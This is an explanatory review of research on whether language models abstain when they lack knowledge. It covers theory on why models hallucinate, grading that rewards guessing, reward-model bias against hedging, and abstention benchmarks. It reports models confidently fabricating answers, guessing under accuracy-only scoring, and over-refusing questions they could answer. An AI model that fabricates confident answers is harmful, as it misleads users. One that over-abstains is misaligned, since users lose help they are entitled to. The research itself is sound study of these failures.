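# Calibrated Abstention by Language Models: Whether They Decline to Answer When They Do Not Know

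## What abstention is, and what it should depend on

A language model abstains when it declines to answer a question because it does not know the answer. Abstention is calibrated when the model answers only if it is likely enough to be right, and otherwise says something like "I don't know". Current models often fall short of this. When they don't know an answer, they may give a false one as fluently as a true one.

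*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026) recounts an example that Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, gave in a lecture at MIT. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was asked what the acronym PGGB stands for. Its suggestions included "Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E)", whose initials do not match, and "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which fits the letters but does not exist.

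A language model may guess even when told to answer only if it knows. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday on that condition. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Researchers call such answers hallucinations. OpenAI's post about the paper, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, defines them as plausible but false statements generated by language models.

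### How a model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole response *x*, made up of tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, is therefore a product:

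*p*(*x*) = *p*(*x*₁) · *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁) · … · *p*(*x*ₙ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ₋₁)

Because the choice of token usually involves chance, one question can yield three different birthdays on three attempts.

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average of −log *p*(*x*) over a very large body of text. This average is small when the model gives high probability to the text that occurred. The result is a base model, which continues text. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example conversations and applying reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. One aim of post-training is to reduce hallucinations.

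A language model assigns a probability to "I don't know" as it does to any other string of tokens. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could avoid every error by always giving that response. Such a model would fail at the aim of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of real text, and they prove lower bounds on the errors to expect from base models that do match it well. It would also be useless, because the value of an "I don't know" depends on which questions receive it.

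### Abstention, refusal and hedging

Models decline questions for several reasons, and a survey from 2025 maps the research on all of them. Wen, Yao and colleagues, in *Know Your Limits*, define abstention broadly, as the refusal to answer a query, and trace it to the query itself, to the model's knowledge or to human values. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, offer an example of each:

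- "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous, because more than one film has that title. Adding the year 2006 makes it clear.
- "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" asks about a book that does not exist. The same question about *Pride and Prejudice* is easy.
- A request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock calls for refusal on safety grounds, whatever the model knows about locks.

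In the survey's formal scheme, the system's designer supplies three scores between 0 and 1: *a*(*x*) for how answerable the question *x* is, *c*(*x*, *y*) for the model's confidence in its response *y*, and *h*(*x*, *y*) for how well the question and response accord with human values. The system abstains completely if any score is 0 and answers normally if all of them are 1. Otherwise, it combines the scores by a rule the designer chooses. Wen and colleagues also sort methods by whether they act during pretraining, during post-training, or at the time of answering. They found no research on abstention in the pretraining stage.

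Calibrated abstention concerns the model's knowledge, the term *c* in this scheme. It takes some care to separate from safety, since the two kinds of refusal can sound alike. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of prompts written from shared templates. One template asks how to find a given person's phone number. A fictional person has no number to know, but if the person is real and the number private, the model should decline even if the number is in its training data. Counting refusals alone would not distinguish the two cases.

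Questions about invented people and books are convenient for testing because no model can have the answer. Ordinary gaps in knowledge are harder to identify, since one model may have a fact that another lacks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) treats identifying these gaps as an open problem in test design. *PhantomBench* (2026), a set of questions about non-existent concepts, gives evidence that a model's behaviour on such questions is a reliable proxy for its behaviour on questions about rare but real concepts. This supports using invented names to compare models, but these tests cannot show whether a particular model has a particular rare fact.

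A hedged response such as "it may have been 1994" gives an answer but expresses less certainty in it. Wen and colleagues place expressions of uncertainty on the same spectrum as outright refusal, and some developers also group the two when they score answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention or hedged answer 0.5, and a wrong answer 0. The developers count hedges as abstentions because they do not want the model to start refusing in other settings where a tentative answer would help. Hedging still differs from abstention in the strict sense, because it gives the reader a claim that could be false.

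Under the same scoring rule, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while an abstention always earns 0.5. Answering therefore has the higher average score only when *p* is above 0.5, which is the threshold. Other rewards and penalties would move the threshold up or down.

### The four outcomes

For any question, the model either has access to the answer or lacks it, and either answers or abstains.

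| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Has access to the answer** | Correct answer | Over-abstention |
| **Lacks access to the answer** | Hallucination, or occasionally a lucky guess | Appropriate abstention |

A model can fail by abstaining too little and making confident errors (hallucination), or by abstaining so much that it is safe but unhelpful (over-abstention). Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, call these failures overconfidence and over-refusal. Reducing one tends to increase the other. Coverage, the share of questions that a model answers, shows how far it has moved towards answering or abstaining.

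Wen and colleagues use a similar table, with human labels for which questions call for abstention. But their measure of missed abstentions also includes wrong answers to questions labeled answerable. This makes sense for gaps in knowledge, because a model should decline a question it would get wrong, even if many people could answer it.

### Access, accuracy and stated confidence

A model has access to knowledge if it can reliably produce the right answer, either from its trained weights or from material supplied to it. Accuracy is the share of its answers that are right, and luck can raise it. A model that guessed birthdays at random would be right about once in 365 attempts, despite having no access to that knowledge.

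A model may also fail to recall a fact it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could complete the original passage when given the text up to the missing name or date. It tested recall by asking about the fact in different phrasings and from both directions, for instance which club a band first played at and which band first played at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them when they answered without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. In a more extreme case from *Inside-Out* (2025), a model ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate but failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts.

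Whether a model abstains should depend on whether it can access the answer when it responds, because a fact stored in its weights doesn't help a user who receives a wrong answer. The right decision can therefore change for the same question, since a model may be unable to answer immediately but able to answer after reasoning or reading a document.

Stated confidence is the certainty that a model reports when asked, in words or as a number. The model generates this report token by token, as it does the answer, and even the report's meaning can be unclear. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) instructed fourteen models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they gave no factual answer. The share of abstentions followed by a 0 ranged from 6.9% to 79.6% across models. When Claude-4.5-Haiku and Claude-5-Sonnet departed from the instruction, they mostly reported figures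 such as 0.95 to 0.98, which plausibly expressed confidence in the decision to abstain. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by instead computing internal confidence from the model's output probabilities or internal activations, though this estimate may also be wrong.

### Tracking

Abstention tracks access when the model would abstain if it lacked the answer and would answer if it had it. Because the definition has both conditions, as some philosophical theories of knowledge do, a single correct "I don't know" cannot establish tracking. Suppose a model declines every question about birthdays. It is right to decline to give Kalai's, but it would also decline to give Albert Einstein's, which it could easily have produced.

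Frequent abstention does not establish that a model's abstentions track what it knows, either. Suppose a model would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and get the other 40 wrong. If it abstains on 40 questions at random, it will on average decline 24 that it would have answered correctly and 16 that it would have gotten wrong. That leaves 36 correct answers out of 60, the same 60% accuracy as if it had answered every question. If it instead abstains on exactly the 40 questions it would get wrong, its abstention rate is still 40%, but all 60 of its answers will be correct.

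Pan and colleagues found something close to this when they asked five models short factual questions under four sets of instructions that called for different levels of caution. Their Refusal Index measures how well a model chooses which questions to refuse, using the rank correlation between its probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. Across the instructions, the standard deviation of the refusal rate averaged 39% of its mean, compared with 9% for the Refusal Index. Telling a model to be careful thus changed how often it refused much more than which questions it refused, although the index was less stable for one model, Gemma-3-12B, at 23%. Even a high index would not prove that abstention tracks access, because a model could get one by using a cruder cue, such as how obscure a name looks.

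### Calibration and discrimination

Two properties of a confidence signal determine how useful it is for deciding when to abstain. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In the example of Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, a model that reports 75% confidence over many questions is well calibrated if it gets 75% of them right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

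ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* the total. An ECE of 0 is perfect.

Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence values are overall. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

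A model that reports 60% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 60 of them right has an ECE of 0, because all its answers fall into one bin where confidence and accuracy are both 60%. But its AUROC is only 0.5, because every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one. The model would answer every question with a threshold of 50% and none with a threshold of 70%, so its confidence can't help in choosing which questions to decline.

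*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) contrasts a flat model of this kind with one that is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The second model has a worse ECE, 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16, but its AUROC is 1, and any confidence cut-off between 60% and 95% removes all its errors and none of its right answers.

Calibration still matters when someone states the threshold as a probability. If Cacioli's second model were told to answer only when it is more than 50% sure, it would answer everything, because it gives even its wrong answers 60% confidence. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* therefore calls for checking calibration alongside the abstention rate. Rescaling can correct the second model's confidence levels, for example by mapping 60% to 0% and 95% to 100%. It can't help the flat model, because that model gives every answer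 the same confidence.

Real models fall between these extremes. Steyvers and Peters report an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions, along with clear overconfidence. Cacioli computed confidence from the token probabilities of four small open models and found AUROCs from 0.760 to 0.847 on a set of trivia questions. The most accurate of the four, Gemma-2, had the lowest AUROC, and the least accurate, the base version of Llama-3, had the highest. Four models are too few to establish a general relation, but they show that a more accurate model can be worse at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

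Both measures need an answer to score, which limits what they can show about abstention. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* therefore leaves abstentions out of its calibration error. A model could then look well calibrated on the questions it answers while declining many that it would have got right. To detect this, Pan and colleagues asked the model the refused questions again, with instructions that removed the option to abstain.

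## Why models guess when they do not know

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026, revised from their 2025 preprint) that pretraining and testing both push language models towards guessing. On their account, pretraining leaves a model prone to errors about facts that follow no pattern, even if all its training text is true. Later training could remove these errors, but most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who select models by test score favour models that guess.

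### Generating text and judging it

To generate valid text reliably, a model has to give valid texts high probability and invalid ones low probability. Its probabilities can therefore also serve to classify a given text as valid or invalid. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which classifies badly in this way must also generate errors. Their theorem uses these quantities:

- *V* is the set of valid texts and *E* the set of errors. Together they make up all plausible texts. For hallucinations, *E* holds every plausible text that contains a falsehood. |*V*| and |*E*| are the sizes of the two sets.
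- *q*(*x*) is the probability of text *x* in the distribution that the training data come from. This distribution contains no errors.
- *p*(*x*) is the probability that the pretrained model gives to *x*, and err is the total probability that it gives to texts in *E*.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the misclassification rate on the question "Is it valid?". Half of the test texts come from the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly from *E*. The classifier accepts a text if *p*(*x*) is above 1/|*E*|.
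- δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted texts and their total probability in the training distribution.

Theorem 1 then holds for any model:

err ≥ 2 · errᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*| / |*E*| − δ

For birthdays, the middle term is only 2/364, or about 0.5%, because each person has two valid responses (the right birthday and "I don't know") and 364 wrong birthdays. If a model misclassified 10% of the test texts, its error rate when generating text would be at least 19.5% minus δ.

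The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. Suppose the classifier accepts a false text. That text makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the classification test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to errᵢᵢᵥ. Now suppose the classifier rejects valid texts that make up a share *r* of the training distribution. This adds *r*/2 to errᵢᵢᵥ. The model must also give rejected texts a total probability within δ of *r*. At most |*V*| of these texts are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so valid texts account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that total and errors account for the rest.

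Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave the accepted texts a total probability of 60% when they made up 70% of the training distribution, scaling up all their probabilities by the same factor would reduce the average of −log *p*(*x*), which pretraining minimises. A small δ is calibration in a narrow sense, since δ concerns the total probability the model gives to a set of texts and uses only one cut-off. When Kalai and colleagues write that a model without hallucinations should be poorly calibrated, they mean that it must depart from the distribution of its training text. Such a model's confidence in its answers could still match its accuracy.

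The link to classification also helps explain which errors are common. Spelling follows regular patterns, so a good model rarely misspells a word. Other tasks follow a pattern that some models represent badly. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, although the answer is 1. Such models process words as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hide the letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. In OpenAI's post, Kalai and colleagues compare them to labelling photographs of pets with each pet's birthday, a task on which no algorithm, however advanced, could avoid errors.

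### Facts that appear only once

For facts without a pattern, the error rate depends on how many of them the training data mention only once. The formal model has *N* training examples, each of which pairs a question with either its answer or an abstention. A question is a singleton if exactly one example answers it, and the singleton rate *s* is the number of singletons divided by *N*. If every question has at least *K* possible wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%:

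err ≥ *s* − 2/*K* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

So if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The other terms in the bound lower this figure to 18% minus δ with 100 million examples and *K* = 364. With a million examples the bound is about 8%, and with 10,000 it is negative and gives no information.

Singletons matter because they indicate how many facts are missing from the data. The model may have memorised the singletons themselves, so its errors need not concern them. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, if 20% of the items in a sample occur only once, the next item has about a 20% chance of being new. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* completes the proof by treating a missing birthday as if it were picked at random after training, since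 the model's output cannot depend on it. The classifier is then expected to err on half of the missing facts, and the factor of 2 in Theorem 1 doubles this to the full share of missing facts.

The supplement also describes a model that nearly attains the bound. It memorises every answer in the data. On any other question, it abstains exactly as often as the training distribution does for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. This model has a δ of 0, but its abstentions reflect how often "I don't know" appears in its training text, rather than whether the model itself knows the answer. The writers of that text may know things that the model doesn't, so adding more abstentions to the pretraining data would not be enough to teach a model when to abstain.

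The result on singletons needs several assumptions:

- Each question has one right answer, which is random and independent of the answers to other questions, and there is only one way to write it. Birthdays in a fixed format fit this well. A person's employer fits it less well, since other facts about the person may give clues.
- The training examples are true and come from the same distribution of questions as the test. Kalai and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume matching questions, but they expect even more errors when the assumption fails.
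- δ is small, which is likely for a base model but not for a model after post-training.

A low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy. Models have often invented book and article references, even though published works tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this may happen because models represent these facts poorly.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained simple models on film facts to predict each item from the one before. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why a 50% error rate does not contradict the bound. They also fine-tuned small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on invented biographies.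 Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training made one of them, T5-Small, more miscalibrated and cut its hallucinations by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. These experiments support the prediction that hallucinations increase with the share of facts seen once, but they do not reliably show how large the effect would be in a large model. The effect of miscalibration is less consistent, as expected, because the theorem gives only a minimum error rate.

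### Right-or-wrong grading

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact. According to the second part of the account, this has not fully happened because right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. A correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and an abstention both earn 0, so any guess with a non-zero chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a model that guessed the birthdays of 3,650 strangers would get about 10 right and 3,640 wrong, and would score about 10 points more than a model that abstained every time.

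In the terms used for the Beam model's rewards, the threshold for answering has fallen from 50% to 0. The argument applies however the model works and whether or not it can search the web. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model still does better by guessing whenever a search fails to settle the question.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, from four prominent leaderboards as of June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (which checks whether a model's changes to a program pass its tests), and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users from 1 to 10. Its scale may still favor guessing, because a response that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, while a fair response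 with factual errors may score 5 or 6.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and abstention hardly arises in some of them, such as IFEval, which includes tasks like writing a summary without commas. However, the sample includes tests that developers regularly report when they release a model. Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this does not measure hallucination, because a model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would have a perfect calibration score.

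SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much an accuracy score can hide. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on it, the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini answered a larger share of all questions correctly than GPT-5-mini. But when it answered, it was right only 21% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-5-mini. If each error subtracted a point, o4-mini would score −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini −5, both below the zero that a model would score by always abstaining.

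GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy came from its abstentions. When told that only correct answers earned credit, it answered nearly every question and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. Only about 9% of the additional answers were correct, so GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, though it had also declined some it would have got right.

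*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, gives a similar example with models from two developers. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both acceptably described 38.8% of the entities, so an accuracy score would rank them equal. But Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained on about 31% and Gemma on under 3%.

These comparisons show that right-or-wrong grading can favour, or fail to penalise, a model that makes far more errors. They do not show that the grading caused the errors, since the models also differ in their training. The argument for a causal link is that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, algorithms and models, so they are less likely to keep a technique that reduces errors but lowers accuracy.

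### Human preferences

Human ratings may also encourage guessing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses and choose the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down responses that admit uncertainty, so models learn to make claims whether or not they have grounds for them.

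*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) cites 2024 experiments by Nirman and colleagues in which many users preferred falsehoods, either confident or unmarked, to an explicit admission that the system did not know.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found the same tendency in five reward models. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and left others direct. All five models significantly preferred a direct wrong answer to the same answer with the hedge. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

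The researchers then identified a direction in each reward model's internal activations that separated hedged from direct wording, and removed it. This reduced the bias in all five models. They then scored direct answers higher on questions where they could pick out the right answer, and hedged answers higher where they could not. This suggests that the models had information about which answers were doubtful, but a general preference for direct wording had masked it.

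The study measured reward models, which may have biases that their human raters lack, and it tested hedging rather than outright abstention. Human feedback can also make models more truthful. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it makes models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can recognise these errors, but few would know whether a model had given the right birthday for an obscure person.

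### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

If hallucination were unavoidable, better incentives could reduce it but never remove it. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) offer a proof that it is unavoidable, using a method called diagonalisation. They list all models as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂, …, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry, and all questions as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂, …. They then define the right answer to question *s*ᵢ as something different from what model *h*ᵢ outputs, so every model is wrong about at least one question. A variant of the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

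*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) repeats this argument and adds others. One concerns the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program, so any model that answers yes or no for every program must be wrong about infinitely many of them.

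Kalai and colleagues reply that errors are inevitable only for base models, because a system can abstain. They describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It answers questions that these cover, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and responds "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. Theorem 1 does not rule out such a program, because the program is not designed to match the distribution of ordinary text and so has a large δ.

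The two sides disagree mainly because they treat abstention differently. Xu and colleagues define one correct output for each question, so "I don't know" normally counts as a failure. Mohsin and colleagues' halting theorem allows only the outputs 0 and 1, so a model cannot abstain. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in some possible world. They construct that world to contradict the model, so the proof does not show that the model's answer is false in the actual world.

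Abstention also has a drawback, which Imamura makes precise. A consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic can prove some sentences, refute others, and do neither for the rest. No program can answer yes to every provable sentence and no to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on the rest. Such a program would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, and a classical theorem shows that no algorithm can do this. A program that is never wrong must therefore abstain on some sentences that the theory can prove or refute, which limits its coverage.

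This limit does not apply to every subject. In arithmetic with addition alone, an algorithm can determine whether any given statement is true, and answering a question about someone's birthday requires only a record of the date. The inevitability proofs also do not establish how often errors occur. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version of Xu and colleagues' result, but argues that the infinitely many inputs on which a model fails can have a very small total probability.

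Kalai and colleagues thus have the stronger case that an error-free system is possible. But their database program is far from a general assistant. To answer most of what it knows without hallucinating, an assistant would need a reliable way to tell which of its answers are right, and the example does not show that such a method exists.

### Whether new scoring would change models

Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks score errors and abstentions, and stating the scoring rule in each question. They argue that existing tests for hallucination have not solved the problem because a few such tests cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing. A developer could use a single test to stop a model from overusing the opening word "Certainly", because the change would hardly affect the model's other scores. But abstaining lowers a model's score on almost every accuracy test,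 so the main benchmarks have to change.

Benchmarks are not part of training, and Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They argue that scores affect models through what developers choose to build and release. Their experiment supports a modest version of this argument. In four models, a method that abstains when two answers disagree reduced both errors and accuracy, but it improved the score once the question stated the scoring rule. The new scoring would thus favour a technique that accuracy scores discourage. The experiment did not test whether developers would adopt it, or whether models trained for such scores would abstain well in ordinary use.

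GPT-5-mini suggests that developers can resist the incentive to guess. OpenAI released it although it scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA's accuracy measure. In *KGHaluBench*, both GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions. Some developers have also begun to report measures other than accuracy. For example, a 2026 report on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

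Changing how benchmarks are scored would also leave some causes of guessing in place. A reward model that gives direct answers higher scores would still reinforce them during training. Users rarely say how serious an error would be, so Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without a stated scoring rule are closer to real use. The model then has to estimate both how serious an error would be and how likely its answer is to be right.

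## How tests establish what a model knows and score its abstentions

A test of abstention must first establish whether the model has access to the answer. Researchers do this in four main ways. They ask questions nobody can answer, make an answer unavailable to the model, choose facts so obscure that most models are unlikely to recall them, or ask the model the same question many times and count the correct answers. All four can mislabel questions, so a test may count an appropriate abstention as a failure or credit one that the model made for the wrong reason.

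### Questions nobody can answer

Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, built SelfAware, an early test of this kind. They collected 2,858 questions from websites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three analysts all judged unanswerable. Some have no answer that scientists agree on, such as whether we are alone in the universe. Others are philosophical, depend on personal taste, call for speculation about the future, or are arithmetic problems with too many unknowns.

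The test also includes 2,337 answerable questions. Yin and colleagues counted a response as an abstention if part of it closely resembled a sentence from a list of expressions of uncertainty. Their score, F1, combines precision (the share of abstentions that fell on unanswerable questions) with recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

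GPT-4, the strongest model tested, scored 75.5% on a sample of 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 84.9%. A model that expressed uncertainty about every question would score 47% on the full set.

The test's weak point is its answerable questions. Yin and colleagues infer that models know the answers because they are in Wikipedia, which models train on. But GPT-4 answered only 42.6% of these questions correctly. If it had said "I don't know" to the rest, those abstentions would have been appropriate, but F1 would have counted them all as errors.

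*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have false premises or outdated answers, and others leave out a necessary detail. For example, a user asks how much Prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg without stating the dog's weight. The main score is recall, but a model could get perfect recall by always abstaining, so the researchers also computed precision, which was generally high.

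Recall ranged from near zero on a set of medical questions to near perfect on a set of well-known unknowns. Larger Llama models did hardly better than smaller ones, and two models fine-tuned for reasoning abstained an average of 24% less than the models they came from. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models tested include GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The language model that judged whether a response was an abstention was wrong about one time in eight, often enough to obscure small differences.

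A model may recognise an unanswerable question from its form, such as philosophical wording or a missing number, without information about what it knows. In Wen and colleagues' survey scheme, tests that use such questions mostly measure whether a model detects unanswerable questions (the term *a*), and only indirectly whether its confidence matches its knowledge (the term *c*).

### Answers made unavailable by construction

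Researchers can get closer to a model's own knowledge by asking for specific facts that they have arranged for it not to have. Ali Şenol, H. Russell Bernard and Huan Liu use three versions of this method in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, a follow-up to the SelfAware study by a different team. Their test, EHQ-3000, has 750 questions in each of four categories:

- **Invented entities:** people, organisations, places, scientific concepts and works that do not exist.
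- **Later events:** facts that became true after the model's training cutoff, the date at which its training data end.
- **Withheld values:** questions about a supplied document in which the word "REDACTED" replaces the answer.
- **Obscure facts:** true facts with a known source that are rarely mentioned.

An invented name could by chance belong to something real, so the researchers documented checks that each entity does not exist. A more serious problem is that models may decline questions about invented things more readily than questions about real things they know little about. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and others real but obscure, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. It used the same question templates for both.

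Models tended to abstain on the invented items and hallucinate about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a real item leaves some traces in the training data, which makes a guess more likely to succeed, while an invented item usually leaves none. A test that used only invented names would therefore overstate how well models abstain in ordinary use, but it could still rank them roughly correctly. In EHQ-3000, models' scores on invented entities and on obscure facts correlated at 0.91. *PhantomBench* also found that behaviour on one predicts behaviour on the other.

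Testing a model on events after its training cutoff requires knowing that cutoff, which developers do not always publish. For DeepSeek-V4, Şenol and colleagues used 31 January 2026 as a cautious upper limit. Models can also guess or predict some events, and 4.8% of responses in this category were correct and unqualified. The time between cutoff and event also varies by model, so a newer model may face questions about events much closer to its training data than an older model does.

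Withholding a value from a document allows the best control, because the researchers can put the value back. They did this for 259 documents and compared each model's responses to the two versions, which gave 3,624 pairs of responses. Models abstained or hedged on 96.6% of the incomplete documents, gave the right value for 99.2% of the complete ones, and did both in 95.8% of pairs. This is close to a direct test of tracking, because it checks whether a model abstains when the value is missing and answers when it is present.

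However, the pairs test access to a document, not to facts stored in a model's weights. Across the study's 14 models, scores on withheld values correlated at between −0.21 and 0.02 with scores in the other three categories, but these estimates are very uncertain because there are so few models. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first on withheld values and tenth on invented entities. Anyone choosing a model to answer from retrieved documents would benefit from testing that ability separately.

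The word "REDACTED" may also make the gap easy to notice. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the background information from mathematics and science problems without marking where it had been. The reasoning models they tested often invented the missing details and then gave a definite answer.

### Obscure facts

Obscure facts most resemble the knowledge gaps that users run into, but a test designer cannot assume that a model doesn't know these facts. In EHQ-3000, 23.6% of responses to the obscure questions were correct and stated without qualification. A test that treated every obscure fact as unknown would count these answers as failures to abstain.

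Calderon and colleagues compared recall of well-known and obscure facts, using visits to Wikipedia pages to estimate how well known each fact was. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least-visited fifth. Without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the unpopular ones. It could therefore recall about 60% of all the obscure facts, stored or not, without reasoning. Reasoning narrowed the difference in recall of stored facts from about 21 percentage points to 12.5.

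### Asking the model repeatedly

Researchers can avoid guessing what a model knows by sampling its answers. For each question, Calderon and colleagues generated eight responses at a setting (temperature 1) that leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. They then computed a grade:

*g* = correct responses / (correct responses + incorrect responses)

A fact counted as known if *g* was above 0.5 on all four questions about it, which used two phrasings in each direction. This is stricter than a single accuracy score, because a lucky answer is unlikely to recur across eight samples and four questions. A model with a 40% chance of answering correctly would still pass any one question about 17% of the time.

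The formula leaves out abstentions, so a model that abstained seven times and answered correctly once would get the top grade of 1. This mattered little in the experiment, where the prompts called for a short answer and under 5% of responses were abstentions or otherwise impossible to grade. A test of abstention would have to follow the same order, first finding out what the model can produce when it has to answer and then asking again with abstention allowed. The method is also expensive. Profiling one frontier model on the 2,150 facts cost roughly $500.

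Sampling a model's answers can also miss facts it has stored. In *Inside-Out*, three small open models answered each of about 1,700 questions 1,000 times. On 56% of the questions every answer was wrong, including 9% on which a score computed from the model's internal activations ranked the right answer first. Such cases matter little for abstention, because the user never receives the right answer.

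Repeated sampling comes closest to measuring whether a model can access an answer, which is what a test of calibrated abstention needs to establish. The result holds only for the conditions of the test, because a different prompt, more reasoning or a web search could change it. The method also needs questions whose answers someone can check.

### The Epistemic Honesty Quotient

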